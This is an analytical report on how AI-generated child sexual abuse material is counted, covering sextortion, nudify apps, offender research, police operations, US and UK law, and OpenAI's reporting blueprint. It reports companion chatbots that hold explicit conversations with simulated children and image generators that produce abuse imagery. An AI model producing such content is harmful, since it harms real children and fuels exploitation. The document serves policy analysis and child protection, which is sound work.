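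Hash lists can help companies block copies of a survivor's old imagery, but not new images that nobody has found yet. Someone abused years ago can therefore face new material indefinitely, without any further contact with an offender.

### Classmates and nudify apps

Nudify apps can harm children who have never been abused or taken a sexual picture. In 2025 IWF analysts noticed that these apps had begun to offer sexual videos as well as still images. In July 2026 the IWF and Britain's National Crime Agency warned parents that offenders could misuse everyday photographs in this way.

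When a classmate makes the fake image, it can circulate around the school, according to NCMEC. The organization lists harassment, bullying and psychological harm among the consequences for victims. It also notes that making or spreading such images can have serious legal consequences for the offender, who may also be a child.

NCMEC gives no figure for how many cases involve classmates. The surveys by UNICEF and Thorn are a better guide to how many children have been depicted in fakes.

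### What children tell Report Remove

Report Remove, the service for British under-18s, provides the closest thing to a running count of children who say someone has faked a sexual image of them. Since 2025, its form has let them say whether they think the imagery is fake. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives the results.

| | All of 2025 | January–June 2026 |
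|---|---|---|
| Reports with imagery the child believed to be faked | 397 | 420 |
| Of these, reports with imagery the IWF confirmed as illegal | 221 (56%) | 268 (64%) |
| Confirmed reports per month | 18 | 45 |

"Faked" is the child's own judgement, and it covers nudify apps, other AI tools, computer-generated imagery and ordinary photo editing. When analysts confirm a report, they confirm that the imagery is illegal under British law, not that AI made it. The IWF is cautious in places, writing that AI "could be adding" to the reports. But in its *Analysis of Report Remove*, an analyst states without qualification that 21% of the year's reports "involved faked imagery", the same 397 out of 1,894.

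Children can wrongly describe a fake picture as real or a real one as fake. Some may not realise that a convincing picture is fake if they have forgotten what they once sent. Others may find it easier to call a genuine picture fake than to admit to having taken it. Blackmailers also send boys collages that combine a sexual photograph with a picture of the boy's face, his contact list and written threats. A boy could reasonably call such a collage manipulated, even though the sexual photograph is real and no AI was involved.

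The monthly rate of confirmed reports was 2.4 times as high in the first half of 2026 as in 2025. This large increase doesn't establish the IWF's suggestion that fakes, which it calls "increasingly prominent", are taking up a growing share of the service's work. The IWF's statement doesn't include the total number of Report Remove cases in those six months. If there were about 2,000, the share of suspected fakes would still be 21%. That total is possible, because reports had already risen by 66% in 2025 and reports of blackmail grew very quickly in 2026. The option to mark an image as fake was also new in 2025, and the IWF thinks its efforts to publicise the service probably contributed to that year's growth.

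Some of the 221 confirmed reports from 2025 may also be among the 491 reports in which the IWF found realistic AI-generated imagery that year, so adding the two figures could count some reports twice.

### Sextortion with fake images

In sextortion, an offender threatens to publish a sexual image unless the victim pays or sends more images. Cases in the British reports usually begin with a real picture. A boy thinks he is exchanging nude photographs with someone about his own age, and once he has sent one, the other person turns aggressive and demands money.

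AI removes the need for that first picture. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send a nude image and the offender then made a fake one and used it for blackmail, though it does not give the number of cases. The IWF is less consistent. It states on one page that offenders can now create fake explicit imagery of young people who have shared nothing, but on another it describes sextortion with AI-generated images as a threat that worries its analysts and writes that extortion gangs "may take advantage" of the technology.

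The British figures for sextortion are much firmer, but they don't separate out AI. Analysts found signs of it in 394 of the 1,175 Report Remove cases they confirmed in 2025, or 34%, up from 23% in 2024, according to the IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’* (2026). Since there were 642 confirmed cases in 2024, the number with signs of sextortion must have risen from about 150 to 394. Boys made 98% of these reports, and most were aged 14 to 17. (The "nine reports a week" in the title would be about 470 a year. The figure probably includes reports in which analysts couldn't confirm illegal imagery, because 394 works out at fewer than eight a week.)

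The count is probably too low. Analysts tag a case as sextortion mainly when the child mentions it or the threat is written on the image, so a frightened child who sends in a picture without explanation usually isn't counted.

In October 2026 the IWF announced that sextortion reports to Report Remove in the first half of the year had already passed the total for 2025. According to the IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*, 95% of the reports involved boys. The record covers sextortion with any kind of image, but it is easy to mistake for an AI statistic because it came two months after the figures on suspected fakes and in the same week as the announcement about AI-generated images. Some of the children who reported suspected fakes may also have been facing blackmail, but the August statement doesn't include the size of that overlap or the number of boys who reported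 suspected fakes.

These datasets are best kept apart because their proportions of boys and girls differ so much. Girls make up 97% of the children in the AI-generated stills that analysts find, while boys appear in 79% of the still images confirmed through Report Remove. Someone who saw only the first figure would conclude that sexual imagery online hardly affects boys. The second figure depends on who chooses to use the service, and boys facing blackmail have an urgent reason to do so.

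### Grooming with AI-written messages

There is little evidence on how often offenders use AI to groom children. NCMEC lists it as a risk and says people can use generative AI to create fake social media accounts and communicate with a child, but it gives no number of cases.

The nearest count of grooming with AI is NCMEC's category for other uses of AI in child sexual exploitation, "such as chat-based exploitation". It had just over 3,000 reports in 2025, less than 1% of the AI-related reports that did not come from Amazon. The category could include both adults who used AI to write to a real child and adults who acted out abuse in a conversation with a chatbot, where no child was present. More grooming cases may be among the 133,000 reports that did not explain how AI was involved.

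The count could be low even if offenders often used AI to write grooming messages. Neither the social network nor the child can easily tell whether a person or a program wrote a message. The AI company may see a request for a friendly message and not know who will receive it. Unless police find both the AI request and the message to the child on the offender's devices, the case looks like any other grooming case, and its report carries no AI label.

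### Companion chatbots that simulate children

AI companion sites let users hold long conversations with an invented character. In 2025 the IWF found some that offered explicit conversations with simulated child characters and could generate illegal images alongside the chat. The sites were on the open web, and members of the public had reached them by clicking advertisements on mainstream social media.

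The advertisements suggest that these services were looking for ordinary customers and that a large platform had accepted their money. But this again rests on what analysts observed. The IWF doesn't say how many such sites it found, how many people used them or how many of the year's AI-generated images came from them.

The IWF's statistics can include the images from these sites but not the conversations, while NCMEC's can include both, so the UK and US figures for the same site could be largely unrelated.

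The harm to children is also less direct than in the other cases, because no child takes part in the conversation. A real child is involved if the images use that child's likeness, or if the model that generated them was trained on photographs of abuse. Otherwise, any harm to children would have to come through the chatbot's effect on its user.

### The victims NCMEC has identified

NCMEC reports that investigators identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025. In many of these cases, the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. In AI-related sextortion, by contrast, NCMEC describes the offender as someone the child does not know.

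The figure of 275 is certainly a minimum. Report Remove confirmed 221 reports of suspected fakes in 2025 from the UK alone, although one child can make several reports and some of the fakes may not have involved AI.

In its finding about people close to the child, NCMEC does not say how many cases "many" means or separate relatives from teachers, neighbours and classmates. Offenders known to the child are also likely to make up a larger share of the identified cases than of all cases, because investigators can identify a victim more easily when the offender knows the child. If police find altered pictures of a man's niece on his computer, her family can quickly name her, but police may never identify a child whose photograph he took from a stranger's social media page.

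## Does more synthetic material mean more abuse?

Nobody has shown whether AI-generated CSAM raises or lowers the amount of contact abuse, in which an offender sexually abuses a child in person. Debate often conflates three claims: that making the material harms the children it depicts, that viewing it makes people more likely to commit contact abuse, and that its volume stops police from rescuing other children. There is strong evidence of harm to the children depicted, but only weak evidence that the material either increases or reduces contact abuse. Europol and the IWF mostly describe the burden on police without measuring it.

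### Seven mechanisms of harm

*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes seven ways the material does or could do harm. It reviews reports by charities and companies, news stories and older research, and presents no new data. Portnoff works for Thorn and Buckley used to head child safety at Google, though both wrote in a personal capacity. The paper doesn't grade the evidence for each mechanism, so the last column below is a judgement based on the kind of source it cites.

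| Mechanism | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Depicting real children | Images in which analysts recognised victims; survivors' accounts; research on older CSAM | Strong |
| Coercion, grooming and sextortion | Police warnings; one analysis of blackmail reports | Strong that it happens, weak on how often |
| Young people targeting classmates | Surveys and school cases | Strong |
| Normalisation and desensitisation | Theory; surveys of people who view CSAM | Weak |
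| Gateway to offending | Theory; older research on CSAM offenders | Weak |
| Hindering detection and protection | Accounts by analysts and investigators | Plausible but unmeasured |
| Profit | Prosecutions and documented sales | Strong that a market exists, weak that it adds to contact abuse |

Three of these mechanisms (depicting real children, coercion and the targeting of classmates) harm a child whether or not a viewer goes on to commit contact abuse. In a Spanish case from 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of nudify apps, and investigators identified 11 boys who had made or spread the pictures, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026). South Korea had a much larger wave of sexual deepfakes in 2024, which affected more than 200 schools and universities. Over 80% of the people police arrested there were teenagers.

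Some of the evidence on whether fakes cause psychological harm is drawn by analogy from survivors of recorded abuse. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70% of survivors whose abuse had been recorded constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen the images, and 30% said it had happened. Someone can also recognise a child from a fake, but the survey came before realistic AI images. Ó Ciardha and colleagues write that it isn't yet clear whether fakes cause a distinct kind of trauma.

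On coercion, an analysis by Thorn and NCMEC of financial sextortion reports found that 11% of those with enough detail to identify the blackmailer's tactics involved threats with fabricated sexual images of the child. "Fabricated" could include ordinary photo editing. Europol's *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2026) gives a 70% rise in NCMEC's reports of financial sextortion, from 13,842 in the first half of 2024 to 23,593 in the first half of 2025. Those totals don't separate out cases involving AI either.

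The normalisation and gateway mechanisms concern viewers and involve more steps. Some heavy users of legal pornography may need increasingly extreme material to get the same effect, and may turn to synthetic abuse images because those are easy to get. Other people have long been attracted to children but hold back out of conscience or fear of the law. Images that seem to have no victim could weaken that restraint, and online groups that approve of them could weaken it further. Each step is plausible, but Ó Ciardha and colleagues concede that evidence of a direct link between beliefs that minimise harm and the risk of offending is "scant".

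### Could synthetic material replace real abuse?

The substitution hypothesis is that synthetic material could displace the abuse of real children. In its strictest form, it applies only to images of invented children made by a model trained without abuse imagery. Moen and Sterri explored the idea in 2018, before current image generators existed. According to a summary by Ó Ciardha and colleagues, the two philosophers argued that material may not be inherently harmful if no real child is involved, and that it might prevent some offences by giving people another outlet.

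*Fantasy Sexual Material Use by People with Attractions to Children* (Lievesley, Harper and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothesis a psychological basis. Many people attracted to children never commit an offence, and attraction is the main motive for only about 25% to 50% of those in prison for child sexual abuse. Under the "motivation-facilitation" model, attraction leads to an offence only when combined with something that makes offending easier, such as antisocial traits, alcohol or access to a child. If fictional material satisfies the motive without adding to these facilitating factors, it should lower the risk of an offence.

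The hypothesis is appealing for two other reasons. Someone who looks at a picture of an invented child instead of a recording of real abuse does not add to the circulation of such recordings, which survivors dread. People who film abuse for money might also lose customers.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues use the same model to reach the opposite conclusion. They think AI-generated CSAM can itself make offending easier, because it lowers inhibitions and is always available. The disagreement is therefore about how the material affects the people who use it, and there is very little direct evidence on that.

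The most relevant data that Lievesley and colleagues cite come from owners of child-like sex dolls, who expressed less inclination to abuse a child and were less preoccupied with sex than non-owners attracted to children. Lievesley and colleagues call these data preliminary. Owners may have differed from non-owners before they bought a doll, and what people say about their inclinations is weak evidence of what they do. Some population-level studies, including a 2011 study of the Czech Republic, also found lower rates of sexual offending when pornography, including CSAM, was more widely available. A comparison of one country over time can't separate the effect of access from the effects of everything else that changed.

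One reply is that the hypothesis describes very little of the material that exists. A widely used set of training images contained links to CSAM. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that the models offenders train on known victims include free ones based on a survivor now in her 20s. Many other pictures show classmates, celebrities or children from the offender's neighbourhood. All of these have a victim, so they can't be a victimless substitute. This is a strong reply to anyone who defends AI-generated CSAM as it is now, but it doesn't refute the idea in principle, since someone could in theory make pictures without using any real child.

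Ó Ciardha and colleagues also reject the comparison with supervised drug treatment. A clinic controls the dose and watches the patient, but people use AI-generated CSAM alone, in unlimited amounts, and can make it as violent as they like. The researchers concede that a carefully controlled synthetic material, distinct from AI-generated CSAM, might help some individuals avoid offending. But they regard the claim that AI-generated CSAM is harmless as extraordinary and put the burden of proof on whoever makes it.

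The IWF goes further and writes that there is "no evidence" that the material works as harm reduction, citing an earlier statement of its own. The doll study is at least weak evidence for a related idea. A lack of good evidence for substitution also isn't evidence that the material increases abuse.

A third version of the dispute concerns markets. *Abuse at scale*, an article from Global Initiative, a research group on organised crime, rejects the idea that synthetic material will replace real exploitation and says that "evidence suggests the opposite". It then says only that synthetic material has the "potential" to attract new offenders and that higher demand "could" drive up trafficking, and gives no data on whether either has happened.

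Both sides could be right, because synthetic material might make some people less likely to abuse children and others more likely. In an invented example, 10,000 people already want abuse material, and 2% of them would commit contact abuse in a given period. Synthetic material lowers that rate to 1.5%, which means 50 fewer offenders. It also attracts 20,000 newcomers and raises their rate from 0.1% to 0.4%, which means 60 more offenders and a net increase of ten. With only 10,000 newcomers, there would be a net decrease of 20. Even solid proof that some users substitute synthetic material for contact abuse therefore wouldn't settle the effect on children overall.

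### What can studies of people who view CSAM establish?

Studies can establish that viewing child sexual abuse material and committing contact abuse often occur in the same people, but they have not established that viewing causes the abuse. Almost none of them concern AI-generated images.

*Risk Factors for Child Sexual Abuse Material Users Contacting Children Online* (Insoll, Ovaska and colleagues, 2022) reports an anonymous survey of 1,546 people who were searching for CSAM on the dark web. 42% said they had sought direct contact with children online after viewing CSAM, and 58% said they had feared that viewing it might lead to sexual acts with a child or adult. Those who viewed it more often were more likely to report having sought contact.

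That is a good reason to take viewers seriously as a risk. But the respondents volunteered for a survey called "Help us to help you", which probably appealed most to people worried about their own behaviour, and there was no comparison group of similar people who did not view CSAM. A strong sexual interest in children could also lead someone both to view more and to seek contact, so seeking contact after viewing doesn't show that viewing caused it. The IWF nevertheless concludes from this study and an earlier survey that there is a "clear link" between viewing, desensitisation and lower inhibition. The surveys support an association between viewing and seeking contact, but they did not measure desensitisation over time.

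Studies of convicted offenders look backwards, so the contact offences they count may have come before the viewing. *Legal revision of "child pornography" (§184b German Criminal Code)*, a German article, cites a meta-analysis of 21 studies and 4,464 online offenders. One in eight had a known contact offence by the time of their latest conviction. In the studies that also asked the offenders, 55% admitted to one. The gap suggests that official records miss most contact abuse by these men, although the two percentages come from different sets of studies.

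Researchers can establish whether viewing came before contact abuse by following people over time. *The consumption of Internet child pornography and violent and sex offending*, a 2009 study, cites a follow-up of convicted CSAM offenders in which 1.3% committed a new contact offence within two and a half years. This low rate counts against the idea that most viewers go on to commit contact abuse. But it includes only offences known to the authorities, the follow-up was short, and conviction may have made the men more careful or put them under supervision.

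Other differences between offenders also make cause and effect hard to separate. *Understanding Variations Among Individuals With Child Sexual Exploitation Material Offences* (Baskurt, O'Donaghy and Babchishin, 2026) compared 238 men who had only image offences with 94 who had also committed contact offences, and combined the results with earlier research. The men with both kinds of offence were 0.44 standard deviations higher on prior offences and 0.28 higher on emotional identification with children. These differences are modest and the groups overlap a lot, but any study that compares heavy and light viewers still has to account for such traits, or it may attribute to the images a risk that was already there.

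D'Urso and Giuliani (2026), in *Developmental and Psychological Profiles, Risk Assessment, and Recidivism*, reviewed 29 studies of online and contact offenders. Most of the research on offenders' backgrounds and psychology collected data at a single point in time or looked back at the past, and they conclude that such studies can't establish causation. Even the best long-term studies had few new contact offences to analyse. None of the 29 studies used an adolescent sample, so this research provides little evidence about the teenagers who make many school deepfakes.

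Accounts of escalation are common but biased. In *The Lived Experiences of Men Who Engage in Online Child Sexual Exploitation*, an interview study, participants often described moving from legal pornography to more extreme material as they became desensitised. The researchers interviewed only men who had offended, which excluded people whose habits never went that far. Claims about computer-generated and cartoon material have had even weaker evidence behind them. *The Characteristics of Virtual Child Sexual Abuse Material Offenders*, an analysis of newspaper coverage, traces them to people such as the director of a survivors' centre, a prosecutor, and an offender who feared he might do something worse.

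The IWF cites the paper by Ó Ciardha and colleagues for the claim that synthetic material reinforces sexual interest in children. The paper, in turn, cites earlier IWF reports for the claim that some offenders see synthetic material as a gateway to other CSAM. Those reports are useful evidence of what some offenders intend, but neither the IWF nor Ó Ciardha and colleagues have followed people who view AI-generated CSAM to see what they do.

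### What have police operations found?

Police cases can show that synthetic material and contact abuse occur together, but the two best-known European operations are weak examples.

Operation Cumberland began with a Danish man who ran a subscription site for AI-generated CSAM, with about 1,500 members and customers in 29 countries. Europol reports that police identified 273 suspects and arrested 25. They also searched 33 houses, according to Good Morning America's *EU launches global sting operation against AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. Jacobs (2025), in *Operation Cumberland*, reports that Australian police charged two alleged subscribers with possessing child abuse material, not with contact abuse.

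Europol's threat assessment gives no number of children safeguarded in Operation Cumberland. For Kidflix, a CSAM streaming site that police closed in 2025, it reports 39 children safeguarded, about 1,400 suspects and 79 arrests. This comparison doesn't show that buyers of synthetic material are less dangerous, because the Kidflix investigation was much larger and police may have chosen to arrest suspects who had access to children.

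Operation Torch, in May and June 2026, led to 28 arrests and the rescue of three children, according to OCCRP's *Seven-Country Operation Nets 28 Child Abuse Suspects* (2026). Investigators had traced cryptocurrency payments for access to dark-web forums with videos of abuse. World Border Security Congress' *28 arrests in international strike against child sexual exploitation* reports that one suspect also made extensive use of AI to generate illegal material, but neither account connects him to the three children. Global Initiative places Torch in "seven European countries", although one was Canada, and presents it alongside Cumberland as a sign of the scale of the AI threat. The published accounts, however, describe an operation against buyers of abuse videos and mention heavy AI use by one of the 28 suspects.

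A larger collection of cases would still not show what share of people with synthetic material abuse children. Police have more reason to search a home if they think a child there is at risk, so contact abusers will be overrepresented among the people they arrest.

### How much does it slow investigators down?

An investigator may be able to tell that AI made a picture but not whether the child in it exists. The child may be invented, or the picture may combine synthetic parts with photographs of a real child. Norwegian police described this problem to the broadcaster NRK (Løndal and Edvardsen, 2026, *Politiet ser en økning av KI-generert overgrepsmateriale*).

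When synthetic pictures are realistic, police can mistake a photograph of abuse for a synthetic picture, so that nobody looks for the child, or they may search for a child who doesn't exist. Missing a real child is much worse, so police have good reason to investigate doubtful pictures as if they were real. A fairly small amount of synthetic material can therefore take up a lot of their time.

Some of the few police figures come from Norway, where the national criminal investigation service, Kripos, had registered 395 cases of AI-generated abuse material by mid-October 2026, more than in all of 2025. In the South-East police district, over 10% of tips about abuse concerned such material. That is far above AI's 0.16% share of the IWF's reports in 2025, but the district receives more of these tips than any other in Norway, and its figure counts tips rather than webpages, as the IWF's does.

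Those figures count cases and don't measure the time spent on them. If synthetic cases made up a tenth of a district's total and took as long as other cases, they would take up a tenth of its casework time, or a quarter if each took three times as long. Some of that time would still go to real victims, because some synthetic pictures show real children.

Most other evidence is testimony. The New York Times article that The Star reprinted in July 2025 described police as "inundated" with requests to investigate AI-generated images. Europol's 2026 assessment lists victim identification and investigative capacity among the difficulties that AI-generated CSAM creates, but gives no figures for hours worked or backlogs. In a survey that Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite, 56% of law enforcement professionals had come across nudify tools used on minors. This shows that such cases are common, but doesn't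 measure how much work they cause.

Europol publishes figures on the work that synthetic material could disrupt. Twice a year, it brings specialists together to identify victims from seized imagery. From 2014 to 2026 they analysed 8,585 datasets, and national police identified 1,190 victims in follow-up work, about one for every seven datasets, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol identifies 12 children amid over 300 exploitation datasets analysed*. These figures don't show how many datasets contained synthetic imagery. If Europol recorded that, along with the hours spent on each dataset, it could measure directly how much work synthetic material adds.

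### What could settle the question?

Report counts can't show whether more synthetic material means more abuse, even if every company searched equally hard and labelled every file correctly. Before generative AI, a new set of realistic abuse images usually meant that someone had abused or exploited a child. Now one person can make thousands of images from a few ordinary photographs, or from none, so the number of images can multiply whether contact abuse rises, stays level or falls.

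Researchers can't ethically give the material to a random half of a group and see who offends. The closest they can come is a long-term study of people who already view CSAM or worry that they might. They would first record what kind of material participants use, their sexual interests, their antisocial traits and any past offences, then follow them for years through police records and confidential self-reports. They could compare people who use only synthetic material with similar people who use recordings of real abuse, or who use neither.

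If 1.3% of one group committed a contact offence during the follow-up, such a study would need about 1,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting twice that rate in the other. Baskurt and colleagues had 332 new cases. Confidential self-reports would probably reveal more offences and so reduce the number of people needed, but participants would have to trust the researchers enough to admit to serious crimes.

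To find out whether more children are being abused, researchers could repeat surveys of young people, as with deepfakes, but ask about contact abuse. They can also survey men anonymously about their behaviour. *The Prevalence and Correlates of Child Sexual Offending Behaviours and Attitudes* describes the methods of a survey of men in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which covered sexual interest in children, behaviour towards children and pornography use. One round covers only a single point in time, but later rounds with a question about synthetic material could show whether its use and contact abuse were rising together.

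Even then, the trends might share some other cause. Comparing countries could help, because governments are criminalising AI tools for making CSAM at different times. If use of the material fell after a new law in one country but not in a similar one, researchers could check whether abuse in the two countries also began to diverge. They would need survey data from before the law took effect.

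## What did OpenAI propose, and would it improve the figures?

OpenAI's blueprint would probably make individual reports more useful to the police, but it would do little to make the yearly totals easier to interpret. Its proposals to bundle reports and detect failed attempts could change the totals even if nobody behaved differently. Its proposed AI labels also wouldn't show what part AI played, which was the information missing from Amazon's reports.

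The blueprint has three priorities. It asks states to update their criminal laws to cover AI-generated and digitally altered material and attempts to make it, and to protect good-faith safety work by companies. It asks providers to send NCMEC fuller and better organised reports. It also asks developers to build AI systems that refuse abusive requests, detect users who keep trying and pass serious cases to human reviewers.

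Two state attorneys general, Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Derek Brown of Utah, gave feedback on the draft, as did NCMEC and Thorn. In a joint foreword, Jackson and Brown welcomed the blueprint but cautioned that the strength of any voluntary framework "depends on the specificity of its commitments" and on the industry's willingness "to be held accountable against them".

The blueprint is weak by that standard. OpenAI qualifies many of its recommendations to companies with "where feasible" or "where available", and sets no targets or deadlines. It calls for "periodic evaluation" without saying who should carry it out, and it doesn't ask companies to publish the results. NCMEC's president, Michelle DeLaune, said she was "encouraged" to see companies like OpenAI reflect on safer design, but did not endorse any particular recommendation.

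### Do 45 states have a law, or 30?

The blueprint's count of 45 states with explicit laws comes from Enough Abuse, a campaign that tracks state laws, and is based on the laws in place in August 2025. The other five states and the District of Columbia had none. More than half of the laws dated from 2024 and 2025.

*Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, an August 2026 article from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), gives a lower count for a later date, at least 30 states by July 2026. The counts probably differ because Enough Abuse includes laws on AI-generated or computer-edited material, while NAAG's count covers only states whose child pornography statutes expressly cover AI content. A state that bans edited photographs of real children might therefore appear in Enough Abuse's count but not in NAAG's.

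Even states that pass both tests ban different material. Alabama and Arkansas require an image to be "virtually indistinguishable" from a real child. California's law uses a looser standard, covering AI-generated data showing what "appears to be" a person under 18. The number of states with a law is therefore a poor measure of how much of the material is illegal in each.

New state laws would also have little direct effect on CyberTipline figures, because providers' duty to report comes from federal law. Their effect should appear later, in arrests and convictions. A rise in those numbers would be hard to interpret too, since prosecutors in many states have only recently gained an explicit law to use.

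Defendants charged under the main federal child pornography statute can argue in some cases that no actual child was used to make the image. Wholly synthetic images therefore tend to fall under the obscenity statute, which doesn't require the child to exist but carries weaker consequences. The ENFORCE Act would make those consequences match the main statute's, for example by requiring offenders to register. The Senate passed it in December 2025, but the House had not done so by August 2026. A second bill, the Protecting Our Children in an AI World Act, would abolish the defence that no actual child was used. It was still in a House committee in July 2026.

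### Can a failed request be a crime?

OpenAI wants states to make clear that a deliberate attempt to produce, solicit, upload or distribute CSAM is a crime even if a safeguard blocks it. When an AI system refuses a request, no image exists, so a law against making or possessing one may not apply.

This is a sensible response to a problem that safeguards create. The better a company's refusals work, the fewer completed crimes there are to charge. It would also let police act against someone who tries repeatedly, before that person finds a system that complies.

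Proving intent will be harder than proving possession. Prosecutors would have to show that the user wanted illegal imagery, and a single ambiguous sentence might not be enough. A company's record of the whole exchange would often be the main evidence, so OpenAI's advice that providers report the request, its timing and any repeated attempts would matter more if states followed its advice on prosecuting attempts.

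### The ruling on images kept at home

The blueprint also recommends that states ban "knowing and intentional" possession of AI-generated CSAM. A federal appeals court has since put such a ban in doubt for images kept at home that depict invented children.

On 25 August 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of one charge against Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man accused of making, sharing and possessing obscene AI-generated images of children. The government accepted that the images did not depict an actual child. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the opinion, which turns on four decisions of the Supreme Court:

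- *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects the private possession of obscene material at home.
- *New York v. Ferber* (1982) allows states to ban the distribution of sexual material made with real children, whether or not it is obscene.
- *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) allows states to punish possession of such material even at home, because real children are harmed in making it.
- *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) struck down a federal ban on images that only appeared to show children, because no child was involved.

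Anderegg's case fell between them, because the images were allegedly obscene but showed no real person. The government argued that such images could help offenders groom children, make abuse seem normal, sustain the market for real abuse material and make real cases harder to prosecute. The judges said the Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002 and that they had to follow that decision, despite "some misgivings".

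The ruling is narrow, and the charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a child under 16 still stand. The case did not concern altered photographs of real children, which the Supreme Court described in 2002 as closer to ordinary CSAM. The ruling also depended on the privacy of the home. In January 2026, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a similar possession charge against a man named Yener because police had found his phone on him at a diner and other material in a storage unit, according to NAAG.

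The Seventh Circuit covers only Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, but the Supreme Court decisions behind the ruling apply nationwide, so defendants can raise the same argument against state laws. The blueprint doesn't discuss this problem. OpenAI could have anticipated it, because the trial judge had dismissed the charge in February 2025, more than a year before the blueprint came out.

The weak evidence on contact abuse also matters legally. In 2002 the Supreme Court left room for the government to show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual material and the abuse of children. The appeals judges found that prosecutors had only repeated the old arguments, and the judges' own look at some of the research was inconclusive. A good long-term study could change what the law allows. Two of the three judges also suggested in a separate opinion that if developers train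 image generators on photographs of real abuse, demand for synthetic images might increase demand for the real ones, but the record contained too little evidence to decide that.

In Britain, possessing a realistic AI-generated sexual abuse image of a child is already a crime, at home or anywhere else, whether or not the child exists. In the European Union, private possession came up in negotiations over a new criminal law directive, which is separate from the rules on scanning messages. In July 2025 the IWF objected that the proposed text contained a "loophole" for AI-generated material kept for personal use.

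### Laws against the tools

OpenAI's list of state reforms covers images and attempts, but it does not include an offence of building or sharing an AI model designed to make CSAM. The British government's Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 included an offence of possessing, adapting or supplying image generators made for this purpose. NAAG reports that Wyoming has made it a crime to develop such a system, and that Texas has made it a felony to use a child's image with the intent to train one.

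These laws matter because a single specialised model can produce any number of images. An offender may share a model without ever distributing an image, or download one without having made any images yet. But police still have to find the files, which may be on a private computer. The laws' effect would appear mainly in figures for seizures and prosecutions, and hardly at all in providers' reports.

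### Testing without breaking the law

Developers usually find weaknesses in an AI system by attacking it themselves, a practice called red teaming. Testing whether a model will produce CSAM is legally difficult because a successful test could create an illegal image, and federal law has no exception for research. OpenAI complains in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) that companies can't lawfully test their models with such material, "even simulated".

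The blueprint proposes a "safe harbor", meaning legal protection for companies that detect and report abuse, preserve evidence or test their systems in good faith. It would not cover negligent or reckless conduct. OpenAI has backed a similar bill in New York.

A state can't protect anyone from federal prosecution, though, so a New York law would solve only part of the problem. The blueprint also calls for federal protection, with the Department of Justice involved in tests that use images. NAAG points to the department's charging policy on computer hacking, which protects good-faith security researchers, as a possible model. Such a policy would be quicker to adopt than a statute, but a later administration could withdraw it.

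Under a British plan that the IWF welcomed in November 2025, the government could authorise particular AI developers and child-safety organisations to test whether models can produce abuse material. Approving testers in advance gives the public more control than letting a company raise a defence afterwards, though a general safe harbour would let more people test. The British plan also allows testers from outside the company that built the model, which matters because a developer has an interest in the result.

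Authorised testing could also produce a better statistic than any report count. Independent testers could give several systems the same set of requests every few months and publish the share each one refused. The results would measure how well the safeguards work, though not how many people try to get past them, and wouldn't depend on how many customers a company had or how carefully it searched its accounts. The blueprint doesn't propose publishing such results.

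### What the labels would miss

OpenAI wants providers to sort material into three classes: AI-generated with confirmation or high confidence, suspected AI-generated, and unknown. This would be better than one checkbox because police could see how sure a company was, and NCMEC could separate firm identifications from suspected ones. But the labels only record whether something is AI-generated, and a report can involve AI in many other ways.

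| What the company found | Likely label | What the label would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| An old abuse photograph in training data | Unknown, or none | AI had no part in making it |
| The same photograph, uploaded to a chatbot | Unknown, or none | What the user wanted the chatbot to do |
| A request that the system refused | Unclear, since there is no image | Nothing was made |
| A new AI-generated image of a classmate | Confirmed or suspected | The child is real |
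| An AI-generated image on a social network | Confirmed or suspected | Whether the user made it or passed it on |

There is no label for material that a company knows is not AI-generated. Amazon would have had to label its matches with known photographs "unknown" or leave them unlabelled. That would have been less misleading than ticking a box marked "Generative AI", but readers would still have had no explanation of how AI was involved in more than a million reports.

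A second field could fix this by recording AI's role: training data, an upload, a refused request, a generated image, a shared image or a conversation. NCMEC already used similar categories to break down its 2025 figures, but had to classify AI's role as unclear in 133,000 reports. Pfefferkorn asked NCMEC for this kind of detail in January 2026, three months before the blueprint. According to an update to the letter posted the next day, the technical version of the form has no dedicated place for a perceptual hash. Companies that follow OpenAI's advice to include hashes may therefore have no obvious place to put some of them.

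The word "confirmed" could cause new confusion, because Amazon uses it to mean that files really were CSAM, while in OpenAI's scheme it would mean that AI made them. Amazon reports that it sent NCMEC 26,500 reports of "confirmed" CSAM in 2025, out of 1,120,171 reports of suspected CSAM. The 26,500 is the sum of the 4,376 reports it confirmed from its AI account and the 22,124 it filed through other accounts. A report needs to state both whether the file is CSAM and whether AI made it, because a false match with a holiday photograph could be correctly labelled as not AI-generated and still be useless.

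### What would have stopped Amazon's million reports?

Another of OpenAI's recommendations would have improved the 2025 total far more than the labels would have. In the blueprint, OpenAI advises companies to have people review what their software flags before reporting it, and warns against "automated or low-confidence reporting". If Amazon had done that, it would have sent about 4,400 reports from its AI account instead of 1.1 million.

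At ten seconds a file, human review of Amazon's matches would have taken about 3,000 hours, or more than a year and a half of one person's work. Amazon can afford that, but a small company might not be able to. Some reports are also too urgent to wait in a queue. Coffren (2025), testifying for NCMEC before the Senate Judiciary Committee, said that NCMEC's systems flagged more than 1,400 reports a day in 2024 with signs that a child was in imminent danger. To address this, the blueprint asks companies to review the most urgent cases first and mark them clearly.

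The blueprint's other advice on reports is sound and fairly ordinary. It says providers should state who was involved, what they found, and where and when it happened, and include enough of a conversation for police to understand it. NCMEC found that more than 10% of the industry's reports in 2025, or over two million, had too little information to show where the offence took place. About half of those came from Amazon's AI account. NCMEC also named 12 companies, not including OpenAI, for which more than half of all reports lacked this information.

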